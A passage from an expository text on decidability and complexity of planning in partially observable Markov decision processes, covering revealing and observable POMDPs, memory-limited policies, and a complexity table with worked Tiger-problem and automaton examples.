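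Optimal policies always exist in revealing POMDPs, so if the value is 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1. This is not true of POMDPs in general. In the two-state automaton from the undecidability proof, where each 1 turns an "off" automaton on with probability ½, the value is 1, but a blind agent can't attain it. If each visit to a state reveals that state with probability 0.1, the agent can read 1s until it learns that the automaton is on, and then stop. This takes 11 letters on average and succeeds with probability 1.

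Even very rare announcements can greatly change the optimal value. In a Tiger problem where listening gives no information, the value is 0.5. If each step reveals the tiger's position with probability one in a million, the agent can wait for that, and the value is 1. Adding rare announcements to an arbitrary POMDP is therefore not a reliable way to approximate its value.

The benefit depends on unlimited time. Bovy and colleagues proved that planning in a revealing POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, as it is for POMDPs in general. In their proof, they take the POMDP that encodes a quantified formula and reveal each state with probability ½. There is a small but positive probability that no state is revealed to the agent before the end, so the agent must also act correctly in that case to achieve the highest possible value.

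### Observations that are always informative

Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi studied observable POMDPs, in which observations always carry information about the hidden state. If two beliefs about the state differ, the observation probabilities they imply differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of that difference. In the Tiger problem, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 while the agent listens.

In such a POMDP, new observations soon outweigh an error in an earlier belief, so the agent can plan using only a short window of recent actions and observations. For a fixed γ, an algorithm that plans this way finds a near-optimal plan over a given number of steps in quasi-polynomial time, which grows like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

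Lists of MDPs do not satisfy the condition, because two models in the same visible state produce the same observation. The agent can tell them apart only by their transitions, and it may need a long history to do so.

### Policies with limited memory

One can restrict the policy instead of the environment. Requiring only finite memory does not lower the optimal value, because finite plans come arbitrarily close to it, and the threshold problem stays undecidable.

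A fixed number of memory states makes the problem decidable. The policy is then a finite table of probabilities, and its chance of success follows from polynomial equations. For instance, a blind agent without memory can play the two-state automaton by stopping with probability p at each step and otherwise reading a 1. It succeeds with probability

(1 − p)/(1 + p),

which exceeds 0.9 when p is between 0 and 1/19. In general, the threshold problem asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such questions form the existential theory of the reals, whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE.

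Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare general policies with policies that have a fixed number of memory states:

| Question about reaching a goal | Any policy | Fixed number of memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to probability 1? | undecidable | NP-complete |
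| Does some policy succeed with at least a given probability below 1? | undecidable | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The middle row is the paper's own result. A single policy cannot serve as the certificate for this row. In the automaton, the chance of success approaches 1 as p approaches 0, but an agent with p = 0 never stops and never succeeds. Asadi and colleagues therefore give each action a rank k and let the agent take it with probability proportional to εᵏ. Reading a 1 has rank 0 and stopping has rank 1. The list of ranks is short, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the chance of success converges to 1 as ε shrinks.

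The value lost to a memory limit depends on the problem. In the automaton, a deterministic blind agent without memory succeeds with probability 0, while one that can count to ten succeeds with probability above 0.999 by reading ten ones. In the episodic Tiger problem, an agent can listen until one side leads by k and then open the other door, which takes 2k − 1 memory states to keep count. It succeeds with probability 0.970 with three states and 0.995 with five, and each further pair of states cuts the loss to roughly a sixth.

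No algorithm can compute, for every POMDP and every ε, a number of memory states that brings the loss below ε. If one could, another algorithm could solve the polynomial system to approximate the best value for that number of states. This would approximate the optimal value of any POMDP, which is impossible.

A memory limit also affects planning over a fixed number of steps. Bovy and colleagues consider policies that use only the current time and the last observation. Finding the best such policy for a single known POMDP is NP-complete. Each pair of time and observation occurs at most once in a history, so the value depends linearly on the action probabilities at each pair, and some deterministic policy is best. A table of that policy's actions is a short certificate, which shows that the problem is in NP.

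The problem stays in NP when there is a prior over a list of POMDPs, because the list with its prior is equivalent to one larger POMDP. In the worst-case problem, the agent may have to randomise separately at each choice, and the value in each model is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's choices. Bovy and colleagues prove that this worst-case problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even for lists of MDPs.
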